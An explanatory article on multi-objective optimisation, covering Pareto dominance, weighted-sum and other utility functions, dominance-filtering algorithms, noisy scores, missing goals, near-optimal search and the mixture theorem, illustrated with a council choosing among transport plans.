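# Multi-objective optimisation and Pareto-optimal solution sets for agents with conflicting goals

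## Choosing with several goals and no fixed exchange rate

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics and decision theory that deals with choices in which one agent pursues several goals at once. For example, a reservoir operator wants to generate electricity, keep farms supplied with water and avoid floods, and a doctor wants a treatment to work and its side effects to stay mild. Ordinary optimisation needs a single number to maximise, which an agent can supply if it knows how much of one goal it would give up for a little more of another. Often the agent doesn't know this, and there may then be no single best option. Instead, the agent usually discards every option for which some other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. It keeps the rest and picks one of them when its priorities become clear.

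An agent is anyone or anything that makes a choice, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. For example, a city council might be choosing among five transport plans. Its planners have scored each plan on speed and on clean air, and higher is better on both.

| Plan | Speed | Clean air |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 10 |
| E | 7 | 5 |

Plan A is the fastest and plan D is the cleanest. No plan is best on both goals, so the council has to weigh speed against cleanliness.

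### Score vectors and dominance

Write vᵢ(x) for the score of option x on goal i. The option's score vector is the list of its scores, one for each of the n goals:

v(x) = (v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x))

For plan B, that is (8, 6). For goals where less is better, such as cost or delay, we flip the sign of the score so that higher is still better.

With one goal, scores give a complete order: of any two options, one scores higher or they tie. With several goals, each option has a vector of scores, and these vectors give only a partial order. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) trace the whole difficulty of choosing to this in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. If one option is ahead on goal i and behind on goal j, nobody can say which is better without more information about how the goals compare.

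Some pairs do have a clear winner, though. Option x dominates option y when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one:

vᵢ(x) ≥ vᵢ(y) for every goal i, and vⱼ(x) > vⱼ(y) for at least one goal j

The five plans form ten pairs, and dominance lets the council rank only one of them, B over E. In each of the other nine pairs, each plan is better on one goal, but that does not make the two equally good. A and D differ as much as any two plans in the table, and a council that worked out its priorities might strongly prefer one of them.

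The Pareto set contains every option that no other option dominates, and the Pareto front contains the score vectors of those options:

Pareto set = { x : no option y dominates x }

Pareto front = { v(x) : x is in the Pareto set }

For the council, the Pareto set is A, B, C and D, because B dominates E. The difference between set and front matters when two options in the set have identical scores, because they share one point on the front. Writers in the field often use "Pareto front" loosely to mean the options as well.

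### Utility functions and weights

To get from a partial order to a complete one, the agent needs a utility function, which many authors call a scalarisation. It is a rule u that turns a score vector into one number:

u(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) = a single number, higher for better options

The commonest rule is a weighted sum. Each goal gets a weight wᵢ, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the utility of an option is

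u(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

The ratio of two goals' weights is the exchange rate between them. If the council gives speed and clean air 0.5 each, it trades them point for point, and B wins with 7 while every other plan gets 6. If it keeps the planners' scores but gives speed 0.8 and clean air 0.2, one point of speed is worth four points of clean air, and A wins with 8.4.

A utility function need not be a weighted sum. The council might judge each plan by its weaker score, so that speed can't make up for dirty air. Or it might set a minimum for clean air and take the fastest plan that meets it. The council has then already decided that meeting the minimum takes priority over speed, so any plan that misses it loses to any plan that meets it, however fast the losing plan is.

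In much practical work, nobody asks which rule is right. Hayes and colleagues describe a habit they want to replace, common among engineers who build agents by reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for what it does). For the reservoir, an engineer combines a large penalty for floods, a reward for each unit of power and a smaller penalty for unmet irrigation demand into one reward. The engineer trains the agent, looks at what it does, adjusts the numbers and trains again until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this tries only a few exchange rates, with little guidance, and may stop a long way from the best one. It is also hard to predict what adjusting the numbers will do, since doubling the reward for power does not in general double the power. And the engineer ends up guessing at a trade-off that the government or the people living round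 the lake should decide.

Hand-tuning a single reward can give acceptable results when better ones are available. One group of researchers trained a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly, on a single reward that mixed the two goals, and got acceptable results. A later study of the same task tried several utility functions with different settings and found some controllers that were better than the original. This is one comparison on one device, so it is weak evidence of how much performance hand-tuning usually loses.

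Keeping the scores separate also makes mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot uses a single combined score, it can only report that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 lower. If it keeps its goals separate, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which would be an error in a score, or estimated it correctly but gave too much weight to a small risk of a harmless bump, which would be an error in the exchange rate.

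### Origins

The idea of Pareto optimality was first applied to people with competing interests. Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) considers two parties to a bargain, such as Robinson Crusoe offering wages and Friday offering labour, and looks for the contracts where any small change that benefits one party harms the other. Edgeworth called the line of such contracts the contract-curve. Vilfredo Pareto, an engineer turned economist, gave a similar definition for the members of a whole society in 1906. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, notes that Pareto was writing about how well-being is distributed among individuals, before mathematical optimisation existed. Mathematical work on optimising several goals began around 1951. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, studied production, where the "goals" are quantities of different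 goods. He called a set of outputs efficient if no other attainable set has at least as much of everything and more of something, which is almost word for word the modern definition. In the same year Kuhn and Tucker, in *Nonlinear Programming*, stated the general problem of maximising a vector of functions. They showed that, for well-behaved (concave) functions, one can find such a maximum by maximising a sum with suitable positive weights, which they interpreted as prices. Neither work mentions Pareto. Ehrgott traces the phrase "Pareto optimum" to a 1950 book on welfare economics and finds it in mathematical journals only from 1970, by which time the same idea was also called "efficient", "admissible" and "noninferior". Methods for finding these options came later than the definitions. Ehrgott, Köksalan and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty years of multi-objective optimization and decision-making*,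 date substantial progress from the late 1950s and faster growth from the 1970s. They date the flourishing of evolutionary methods, which improve a whole population of candidate options at once, to the 1990s.

### When the agent learns its weights

Not everyone accepts that multi-objective methods are necessary. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton has proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can treat all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. On this view, we can always convert a problem with several goals into a problem with one. In reply, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) divide this conversion into two steps in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. Someone must first specify the utility function and its weights, and then build a single-goal problem whose total reward equals that utility. Whether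 both steps are practical depends largely on when the weights become known, and the survey distinguishes three situations.

In the simplest case, the agent knows its weights before it plans, so it needs only one plan, not a set. If its utility function is a weighted sum, it can combine the goals into one number and use ordinary methods. It may need special methods only if its utility function takes another form and its decisions unfold over time, because standard planning methods calculate long-run value by adding up the value of each step. Suppose an agent has two goals, and its utility is the lower of its two total scores. If it scores (0, 3) one day and (3, 0) the next, the totals are (3, 3) and its utility is 3. Applying the same rule to each day separately gives 0 both times, so adding the daily values gives 0 instead of 3.

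The weights may also become known after planning but before acting. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that has to limit both travel times and pollution. Both can be converted into money, because economists can work out the cost of commuters' lost time and the operator buys pollution credits on an open market. But the price of credits changes constantly, and if the network is complicated, the operator cannot compute a new plan every day. It can instead compute in advance a coverage set, a set of plans that contains a best one for every price. Each morning it looks up the price and uses the matching plan. Computing the set takes more work than computing a single plan, but the operator does it only once, when it has computing power to spare. The argument depends on replanning being slow, since an operator that could easily replan overnight would not need the set.

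Sometimes nobody ever states the weights. In a variation of the example, the economists cannot put a reliable figure on lost time, or the most efficient network needs a new railway line across a beautiful view. The planner may not know how many minutes off the average commute the view is worth, and a committee whose members want different things may give several answers. Roijers and colleagues propose that the software remove the plans that could not be best under any weights and show the rest to the people responsible, who then choose.

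The software has to return a set of solutions whether the weights arrive late or never. If they arrive late, the choice from that set can then be calculated, whereas without weights a person chooses by inspecting it. Roijers and colleagues assume that this person also applies a utility function, but implicitly. This is a substantial assumption, because a person can choose plan B without having in mind an exchange rate that would also settle the next choice. The case for agents with truly incomplete preferences starts from this possibility.

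Hayes and colleagues later added three situations in which preferences change or emerge along the way. An agent may question its user while it is still learning, and use the answers to narrow down the weights. The weights may change during use, as when a new government inherits the last one's programme of military purchases. Or a user may choose from the set, reconsider before the plan is carried out, and choose differently. This review can also change the list of goals. In their example, a city treats pollution as one goal, then sees on a map of the results that a school sits in one of the dirtier spots. It splits the goal into overall pollution and pollution near places such as schools, and plans again.

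### Why real alternatives can be easier to judge

An economist might still put a price on the view by measuring how much value houses lose when they lose it. Roijers and colleagues grant that this is possible in principle, but object that it makes people express their preferences in an unnatural form. Setting weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They point to decision analysis, the field concerned with helping people make hard choices, where the standard practice is to present the alternatives before asking about preferences.

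Part of the reason is that a weight means little until one knows how widely the options' scores vary. Suppose the council decides, before seeing any plans, that clean air matters twice as much as speed, and so gives them weights of two-thirds and one-third. If the plans score between 6 and 7 on clean air and between 1 and 10 on speed, clean air can change the weighted sum by only about 0.7, while speed can change it by 3. Speed will mostly decide the result, even though the council gave clean air twice the weight. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, deals with this through "swing weighting", in which the weight on a criterion reflects the gap between the best and worst options on it as well as its general importance. With the five plans above, both goals run from 2 to 10, so the council can ask a fairly concrete question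 that it could not have framed before it had the table: would it rather go from 2 to 10 on speed, or from 2 to 10 on clean air?

People can inspect four plans on one page, but they need a short list or some other help to choose from several thousand. The same order of work suits both cases, and civil servants already follow it. In the Government Analysis Function's *Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, analysts identify the options, enter their scores in a table and check the table for dominance before asking the people with a stake in the decision what they prefer.

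## Removing options that are worse on the goals taken together

An analyst checks a table for dominance by comparing the options two at a time and crossing out any that another dominates. If two options have identical scores, the analyst keeps only one, because the scores give no reason to prefer either. The remaining options are the Pareto set, with one representative for each tie.

Software usually keeps a running list of undominated options instead of checking every pair. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) describes this as the most widely used procedure. The program takes the options in any order and compares each new option with those on the list. If a listed option dominates the new one or matches it on every goal, the program discards the new one. Otherwise, it deletes every listed option that the new one dominates,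 then adds the new one to the list.

With the council's five plans, A is added to the list first. B is slower than A but cleaner, so both stay, and C and D are added in the same way. E comes last, with 7 for speed and 5 for clean air. A does not dominate E, because A scores lower for clean air, but B does, with 8 and 6, so E is removed. This takes eight comparisons, while comparing every pair would take ten. If E had come first, it would have been added to the list and then removed when B arrived.

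The order in which the program deletes options doesn't affect the result because dominance is transitive: if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. If the program deletes y before comparing it with z, it will still delete z, because any option that dominates y also dominates z.

### The cost of comparing options

A set of n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and checking each pair takes up to one score comparison per goal. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion.

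With two goals, sorting avoids most of this work. The program sorts the plans from fastest to slowest, putting the cleaner plan first when two are equally fast. It then goes down the list and keeps a plan only if its air is cleaner than that of every plan before it. The council's plans come out in the order A, B, E, C, D, with clean-air scores of 2, 6, 5, 8 and 10, so the program drops only E, which scores lower than B. The number of steps grows roughly as n log n, reaching about 20 million for a million options.

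For three or more goals, a program can split the options in half, filter each half and then compare the options left in each. The best-known method of this kind has a worst-case running time that grows as n(log n)^(d−2) for n options and d goals. Chen and colleagues note that such methods have good theoretical guarantees but are usually slower than the running list in practice.

The running list is fast when few options survive and slow when many do. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a million random options with three unrelated goals, it needed about five score comparisons per option. With six conflicting goals, it needed about 332,000. Their method stores the surviving options in a tree and records the highest score on each goal within each branch. If a new option beats one of those highest scores, nothing in the branch can dominate it, so the program skips that branch. In the test with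 six conflicting goals, this cut the work to about 3,150 comparisons per option.

### Weak and strict dominance

Weak and strict dominance are easy to confuse with ordinary dominance. Option x *weakly* dominates y when it is at least as good on every goal, so two identical plans weakly dominate each other. Option x *strictly* dominates y when it is better on every goal. Ordinary dominance is stronger than weak dominance but weaker than strict dominance. Authors do not all define these terms the same way, so each paper's definitions are worth checking.

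Suppose the council receives a sixth plan, F, which scores 10 for speed and 1 for clean air. Plan A is just as fast and slightly cleaner, so A dominates F, but not strictly. A filter that removed only strictly dominated plans would therefore keep F. But if the filter removed every weakly dominated plan, two plans with identical scores would both be lost, because each weakly dominates the other.

### Why the filter needs no weights

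The council can remove E before it has any idea how much speed matters compared with clean air. To see why, call a utility function u strictly increasing if raising the score on any goal, without lowering the score on another, always raises the utility. Now suppose x dominates y. Moving from y to x raises at least one score and lowers none, so

u(v(x)) > u(v(y))

The agent could have chosen x, so y is not its best option. The proof uses no weights and doesn't require utility to be a weighted sum, so it holds for every strictly increasing utility function the agent might have.

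When the filter removes an option y because x dominates it, a finite list always keeps some option that dominates y. If x is also removed, another option dominates x and, by transitivity, y. The same reasoning applies to that option, and because the list is finite, the chain must end at a survivor. With infinitely many options, the chain may never end. For example, if the available scores on a single goal are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, every option loses to the next one and nothing survives.

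Some ordinary utility functions are not strictly increasing. A weighted sum that gives clean air a weight of zero gives plans A and F the same utility. A council that judges each plan by its weaker score is indifferent between (5, 5) and (5, 9). Under such rules, a dominated option can tie for best but cannot win outright, so the options that remain after removing dominated ones still include a best option. Roijers and colleagues make a similar rule strictly increasing by adding a very small multiple of a sum over all the goals. Adding 0.01 times the total score to the weaker score would break the council's tie, giving (5, 5) a utility of 5.10 and (5, 9) a utility of 5.14.

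The proof assumes that more of each goal is always better. Roijers and colleagues consider this a minimal demand and find it hard to think of a natural case that violates it. They add that the filter could not remove anything without this assumption or another in its place. Most apparent exceptions come from a badly defined score. For example, temperature is a bad score for a room because hotter is not always better, but an engineer can instead score the room on how close it is to 20 degrees.

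The proof also assumes that the agent picks only one option, and that the option that dominates the removed ones is still available when it chooses. If plan B falls through because a landowner refuses to sell, nothing dominates E any more. A council that judges plans by their weaker score would then choose E, whose weaker score is 5, compared with 4 for C and 2 for A and D. An agent that may lose options before it acts, or that wants a runner-up, should therefore keep a record of the dominated options.

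Finally, the scores have to cover everything the agent cares about and be correct. If they are forecasts, the people choosing also have to accept the probabilities behind them, and they may not when the goals belong to different people.

### How the filter weakens as goals multiply

The filter removed only one of the five plans. It usually removes a much larger share when there are more options and only two goals, but each extra goal makes a weak option less likely to be removed, because it may beat stronger options on that goal.

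Suppose n options have random scores on d goals, the scores on different goals are independent, and there are no ties. Let M(n,d) be the expected number of options that survive the removal. With one goal, only the top option survives, so M(n,1) = 1.

With more goals, rank the options on the last goal from best to worst. The option in place k has k − 1 options above it, all of which beat it on that goal. It survives if none of them also beats it on all the other d − 1 goals. The options below it cannot dominate it. Because the goals are independent, its place on the last goal carries no information about the rest, and it is effectively a random member of a group of k options. On average M(k,d−1) members of such a group survive on the other goals, so its chance of surviving is M(k,d−1)/k. Adding up these chances over all n places gives

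M(n,d) = M(1,d−1)/1 + M(2,d−1)/2 + … + M(n,d−1)/n

For two goals the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For a thousand options, the formula gives:

| Goals | Expected survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 157.5 |
| 6 | 269.6 |

With ten goals, Chen and colleagues calculate that 765 of the thousand options remain. The remaining share falls slowly as the number of options grows. With ten goals and a million options, about 103,000 remain, far too many for anyone to read through.

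Real goals are rarely independent and often conflict, because money or time spent on one is not available for another. Chen and colleagues model this conflict by drawing options at random from a region where the scores can add up to at most 1. For two goals, their formula gives about 55 survivors out of a thousand options, compared with 7.5 when the goals are independent. For six conflicting goals, it gives 863.

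Goals that rise and fall together have the opposite effect. If two goals always rank the options in the same order, the filter removes the same options with or without the second goal. Judging the filter by the number of goals can therefore underestimate how many options it removes.

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, October 2026) shows this in practice. It compares four ways of using a language model for five software tasks, such as writing code and finding security flaws. The simplest is a single direct query, which the paper calls non-agentic. The others use one, two or four "agents", each a model inside a program that manages its prompts and steps. The study combined these four set-ups with six models and two styles of prompt, ran them on three machines, and scored each configuration on accuracy, delay and energy use.

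For each of the 15 pairings of a task with a machine, they identified the configurations that no other configuration dominated. The 15 resulting fronts had 66 entries, out of 640 tested. Of these, 36 were non-agentic, 23 used a single agent, six used two agents and one used four. Each of the four set-ups made up a quarter of the configurations tested, so the non-agentic and single-agent ones were heavily overrepresented on the fronts. On average, four-agent configurations used 6.36 times as much energy as non-agentic ones and took 6.07 times as long. Most of them could therefore reach a front only by being at least slightly more accurate than every configuration that was faster and used less energy, and they rarely were.

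The average front had 4.4 entries, from 40 or 48 configurations. The formula predicts ten or eleven entries for three independent goals and 4.3 to 4.5 for two. The average was close to the prediction for two goals, probably because energy and delay had a correlation of 0.987 (on logarithmic scales), so the three goals behaved almost like two. The match is partly luck, because accuracy and energy may not be independent either.

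In code generation, one configuration dominated all the others on two of the three machines, so the filter removed every option but one. On the workstation, a single agent with a small model solved every problem in about a minute, and no other configuration matched its accuracy without using more energy or time.

The study also shows why to filter individual options rather than group averages. Four-agent configurations had the highest average accuracy at finding security flaws, 55.4%. Yet the only four-agent configuration on any Pareto front was for a different task, analysing system logs. On one server, a single direct query to a well-chosen model found security flaws with 60.9% accuracy, using a fraction of the energy four-agent configurations usually needed. All six models were small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, so the ranking might differ for today's strongest systems.

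### When a goal is missing from the list

A filter that discards the best option is a more serious problem than a weak one, and this can happen whenever the list of goals is incomplete. Suppose the council forgot about noise. Plan E sends traffic through an industrial estate and scores 9 for quiet. Plan B runs past a hospital and scores 2, and the other three plans score 5. If the council cares equally about speed, clean air and quiet, the totals are 21 for E, 17 each for A, C and D, and 16 for B. The filter removed E in favour of B, but with quiet included, E is the best of the five plans and B is the worst.

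In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), the engineer Downey Brill argued that planners' models often leave out important elements, so the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among the options that a multi-objective analysis throws away. The criticism applied to multi-objective models as much as to older ones that only minimised cost. Adding a second or third goal helps, but the model still treats its list of goals as complete.

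The formula for random options gives an estimate of how many Pareto-optimal options the filter removes when planners leave out a goal. If there are a thousand options and four independent goals, but the planners recorded only three, the filter leaves about 29 options. All of these belong to the true Pareto set, but that set has about 76 options, so the filter has removed more than 60% of it. Whether the best option is among those removed depends on how much the missing goal matters.

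Brill, Chang and Hopkins proposed a remedy in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982). They observed that many plans can be almost equally good on the issues in a model and still differ drastically in what they would do. Some may be much better than others on issues outside the model. So they argued that the computer should produce several plans that are good on the modelled goals but as different from each other as possible, and that people should then consider how the plans compare on the issues the model leaves out.

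The Hop, Skip and Jump method starts by finding a plan that does well on the modelled goals. The planners decide how much worse a plan could be and still be worth considering. The computer then searches within that limit for a plan that uses as little as possible of what the first plan relied on. In a land-use problem, if the first plan puts housing in the north and factories by the river, the second avoids both as far as the limit allows. The computer repeats the search, steering away from all the plans found so far, until it finds nothing new.

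Energy modellers have since taken up this approach widely. Their models usually look for the cheapest power system that meets demand and keeps within limits on emissions. *G-ORACLE* (2026) defines the near-optimal set as every feasible system whose cost is within a chosen margin, or slack, of the lowest:

cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest cost

With ε = 0.05, for example, the set contains every system that costs at most 5% more than the cheapest. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019), Neumann and Brown explored this set for a model of the European power system. They found that accepting a cost just 0.5% above the minimum allowed a wide range of investments. But staying within 10% of the minimum still required wind power (onshore or offshore), some hydrogen storage and a stronger transmission network. They call investments that appear in every near-optimal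 plan "must-haves", and those that appear in none "must-avoids".

A government that faces opposition to onshore wind farms, for example, can use this to look for a plan with few of them and see how much more it would cost, even though the model has no score for public acceptance. Other researchers have searched near-optimal sets for systems that spread investment more fairly between regions, or that work reliably in different weather years.

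*Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) argues that multi-objective optimisation needs a clear formula for each goal, while a near-optimal search can find plans that serve a goal nobody can write as a formula. Planners who care about fairness between regions may therefore be unable to simply make it a goal. The two approaches can also be combined. *G-ORACLE* reports work on near-Pareto-optimal designs, which are close to the Pareto front but not on it.

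The energy results support Brill's claim that plans with almost the same cost can differ greatly in what gets built. They do not show how often one of those plans is much better on a goal missing from the model, because that depends on what people turn out to want. Near-optimal sets are also very large, so a computer can show only a sample. The choice of ε is a rough judgement about exchange rates, because it limits how much extra cost the planners would accept for benefits they haven't yet named.

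### When the scores are noisy

The filter treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 10. This is a problem if the scores come from surveys, simulations or a few test runs, as most do. In the language-model study, Astekin and colleagues calculated the fronts from average scores, mostly over three runs each, so a configuration's slight lead might be due to chance.

Suppose the council's scores are correct on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that plan B is truly one point better than E on both goals. On a single measurement, B will appear to dominate E only 58% of the time. In 36% of cases, each plan will appear better on one goal, and the filter will keep both. In the remaining 6%, E will appear to dominate B, and the filter will discard the better plan.

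Measuring again reduces these errors. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats each dominance relation as probabilistic and takes further samples of the scores. If the council averages four independent measurements of each score, the chance of correctly removing E rises to 85%, and the chance of removing B instead falls to 0.6%. But four measurements take four times as much work as one, so it makes sense to reserve them for pairs of options with close scores.

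Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, points out that noise can exclude an option that belongs in the set or include one that does not. Even if the filter is perfect, noise can mislead the person who makes the final choice, because that person sees the noisy scores and may pick an option that scored well only by luck.

To measure this last effect, Branke simulated many people choosing from one set of options, each with their own weights. Lower scores are better in this example. When the noise rose from a range of ±0.01 to ±0.2, the average score people expected fell from 12.75 to 7.06, but the average true score of their choices rose slightly, from 12.96 to 13.41. For people who judged options mainly by their worst goal, the true score rose from 1.11 to 1.33, a proportionally larger loss. This is a single illustrative example, so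 the sizes of these effects will vary, but people will tend to be disappointed wherever they pick the option with the best noisy score.

### Widening the margin

One change to the filter gives some protection against both noise and missing goals. Instead of discarding y whenever x dominates it, the agent discards y only if x is ahead by more than a margin δ on every goal:

vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y) > δ for every goal i

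With a margin of 1, the council keeps plan E, because B leads it by exactly one point on each goal.

If every measured score is within δ/2 of the true one, a measured lead of more than δ must be real, so the filter never removes an option by mistake. Noise often has no firm limit, so analysts may use statistical limits instead. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (2019) describes one such test, which checks that the two options' confidence intervals do not overlap on any uncertain goal.

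Suppose some goals are missing from the list, and the agent's full utility is a weighted sum of the listed goals plus a contribution m(x) from everything else. If x leads y by more than δ on every listed goal, its weighted sum is more than δ higher whatever the weights are. Option y can then be better overall only if m(y) exceeds m(x) by more than δ. The margin therefore protects the agent against omissions that shift the comparison by up to δ, but not against larger ones. For example, if plan E had trailed B by three points on both listed goals, its advantage on quiet would still have made it better than B, but it would have been removed even with a margin of 1.

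A wider margin leaves more options on the list. With a margin of 1, the council again has all five plans to choose from. When scores are noisy, the extra options may also make the final choice worse, because each one is another chance for the chooser to pick an option that scored well by luck. Branke suggests that it can even help to remove options that appear undominated if their scores are very uncertain. A wide margin therefore makes most sense when the agent expects to learn more before it chooses, either by measuring again or by checking the options for something the list left out.

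Once people can name what was missing, they can add it as a goal and run the filter again, as the city did when it noticed a school in one of its polluted spots. This is the most direct repair, and it works for omissions of any size. But adding every conceivable goal in advance would be a mistake, because with ten independent goals the filter removes fewer than 250 of a thousand options.

Running the filter again also requires that the discarded options still exist. The council can easily keep plan E on file. But when an engineer uses a computer to search through billions of possible designs, the search steers away from those that do badly on the listed goals, so it may never produce the design that would be best once a missing goal is included. The engineer therefore has to build the margin into the search from the start or run a new search when the missing goal comes to light.

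## Which of the remaining options are needed

After removing plan E, the council still has A, B, C and D. Whether it needs all four depends on what it knows about the utility function it will use. If it knows only that more speed and cleaner air are both good, it has to keep all four. If it also knows that it will judge the plans by a weighted sum, it can drop C, even if it doesn't yet know the weights.

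### Undominated sets and coverage sets

Roijers and colleagues make this precise with two definitions. Let F be the family of utility functions that the agent might turn out to have, such as all weighted sums or all strictly increasing functions. The undominated set for F contains every option that is best for at least one function in the family:

U(F) = { x : for some u in F, u(v(x)) ≥ u(v(y)) for every option y }

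The name can mislead. No other plan dominates C, yet C does not belong to the undominated set for weighted sums.

A coverage set is a subset of U(F) that still contains a best option for every function in F:

for every u in F, some x in the coverage set has u(v(x)) ≥ u(v(y)) for every option y

Each family has only one undominated set, U(F), but may have several coverage sets. If two plans have identical scores and are best for some function, U(F) contains both, while a coverage set needs only one. Ideally, an agent would find the smallest coverage set, though that can take more work than finding one that is smaller than U(F).

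### Weighted sums

Suppose the council will use a weighted sum, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on clean air. The utility of each plan is then a straight-line function of w:

| Plan | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 8w | w is at least 2/3 |
| B | 6 + 2w | w is between 0.4 and 2/3 |
| C | 8 − 4w | never |
| D | 10 − 8w | w is at most 0.4 |

C beats B only when w is below 1/3, and it beats D only when w is above 1/2, so at least one of B and D always beats C. C comes closest at w = 0.4, where it scores 6.4 and both B and D score 6.8. The coverage set for weighted sums is therefore A, B and D.

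Weighted sums are a natural choice when the goals have market prices. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a company that mines two minerals whose prices change daily. Its income is a weighted sum of the quantities mined, with that day's prices as the weights. Suppose one site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has a little of both. The third site may never bring in the most money, whatever the prices. If the owner still prefers it, perhaps because it partly satisfies customers for both minerals, the owner's utility function is not a weighted sum of the quantities.

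A, B and D are supported options, because each is best for some choice of weights, while C is unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) explains that supported options lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the score vectors. If the council's plans are plotted with speed on the horizontal axis and clean air on the vertical axis, the line from D to B has a clean-air score of 8.67 at speed 4. C has the same speed but scores only 8 for clean air, so it lies below the line. It would be best for some weights if its clean-air score were above 8.67.

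Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves that the weights for which an option is best always form a convex set. With two goals, this set is a single interval, as in the table. The set is empty for an unsupported option. Bachtler also shows that the options at the corners of the hull are enough to cover all the weights. Suppose the council receives a plan G that scores 9 for speed and 4 for clean air, halfway between A and B. G is best only at w = 2/3, where it ties with both. It is supported, so it belongs to the undominated set, but a coverage set need not include it.

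Authors define "supported" in several conflicting ways, and some definitions require every weight to be positive. According to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026), the definitions coincide for two-goal combinatorial problems, such as choosing which roads to build.

*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that unsupported options may make up most of the Pareto set when decisions come in whole units, and *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) adds that their number may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Supported options can also be poor substitutes for them. Suppose three options score (1000, 1), (1, 1000) and (400, 400). If the weights sum to 1, the balanced option always has a weighted sum of 400, while the better of the other two has at least 500.5. The balanced option is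 therefore unsupported, but each supported option scores only 1 on a goal where the balanced option scores 400. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) proves that, when higher scores are better, this gap can be enormous, and with more goals it can appear on all but one of them. Dropping the balanced option does no harm to an agent that will use a weighted sum, but it could greatly reduce the utility of an agent with another utility function.

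### The mixture theorem

No single plan dominates C, but a lottery between B and D does. If the council picks B with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.6, the average scores are

0.4 × (8, 6) + 0.6 × (2, 10) = (4.4, 8.4)

C scores (4, 8), so the lottery is ahead by 0.4 on both goals. Call such a lottery a mixture, and let its score vector be the average of the scores it might produce. The same pattern holds for any finite list of options:

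*An option is best for at least one choice of weights exactly when no mixture of options is strictly better than it on every goal.*

One direction is easy to prove. If a mixture is strictly better than C on every goal, it has a higher weighted sum than C whatever the weights. The mixture's weighted sum is an average of the weighted sums of the plans in it, so at least one of those plans also has a higher weighted sum than C, which means C is never best.

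For the other direction, suppose C is never best, and imagine a game between the council and a critic who defends C. The critic picks the weights, the council picks a mixture, and the council's payoff is the mixture's lead over C in the weighted sum. If the critic moves first, the council can always reply with a plan that has a positive lead. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the council can secure the same lead by moving first:

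min over w of max over m of w · (v(m) − v(C)) = max over m of min over w of w · (v(m) − v(C))

Here m is a mixture, and w · (v(m) − v(C)) is its lead over C on each goal, weighted and summed. So there is one mixture whose total is positive whatever weights the critic picks. The critic could put all the weight on speed or all on clean air, so this mixture must be ahead on each goal. In the council's case, both sides of the equation equal 0.4. The critic does best with w = 0.4, and the council does best with the lottery above.

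The theorem allows weights of zero, so some dominated options count as "best for some weights". Plan F, for example, ties with A when only speed matters. If every weight must be positive, an option on a finite list is best for some weights exactly when no mixture dominates it. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that this equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many options on a curved front. Some Pareto-optimal options at the ends of the curve may then be best only if one goal has zero weight.

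A third version of the theorem identifies the options that every coverage set must include. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) states this version for games, where an action is the only best one under some belief exactly when no mixture of the other actions is at least as good in every case. Plan G fails this test because an even mixture of A and B has the same scores.

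### The same theorem in games and statistics

Weights are non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. Roijers and colleagues suggest imagining that only one goal is the true one and the agent doesn't know which. The weight on speed is then the probability that speed is the true goal.

If we replace goals with possible states of the world, the mixture theorem becomes the Wald–Pearce lemma, a standard result in game theory. The lemma says that an action is not a best response to any belief exactly when some mixture of actions does strictly better in every state. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) proves it with the minimax argument above.

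They also give an example in which mixtures rule out more than single options do. A firm can bet on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait for more information, but waiting multiplies its earnings by a factor δ, so it then earns at most 5δ. Either bet guarantees at least 3, so waiting is a mistake if δ is below 3/5. But tossing a coin between the two bets guarantees an average of 4, so waiting is a mistake whenever δ is below 4/5. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) includes a game in which one strategy, like plan C, is never a best response even though no other single strategy dominates it.

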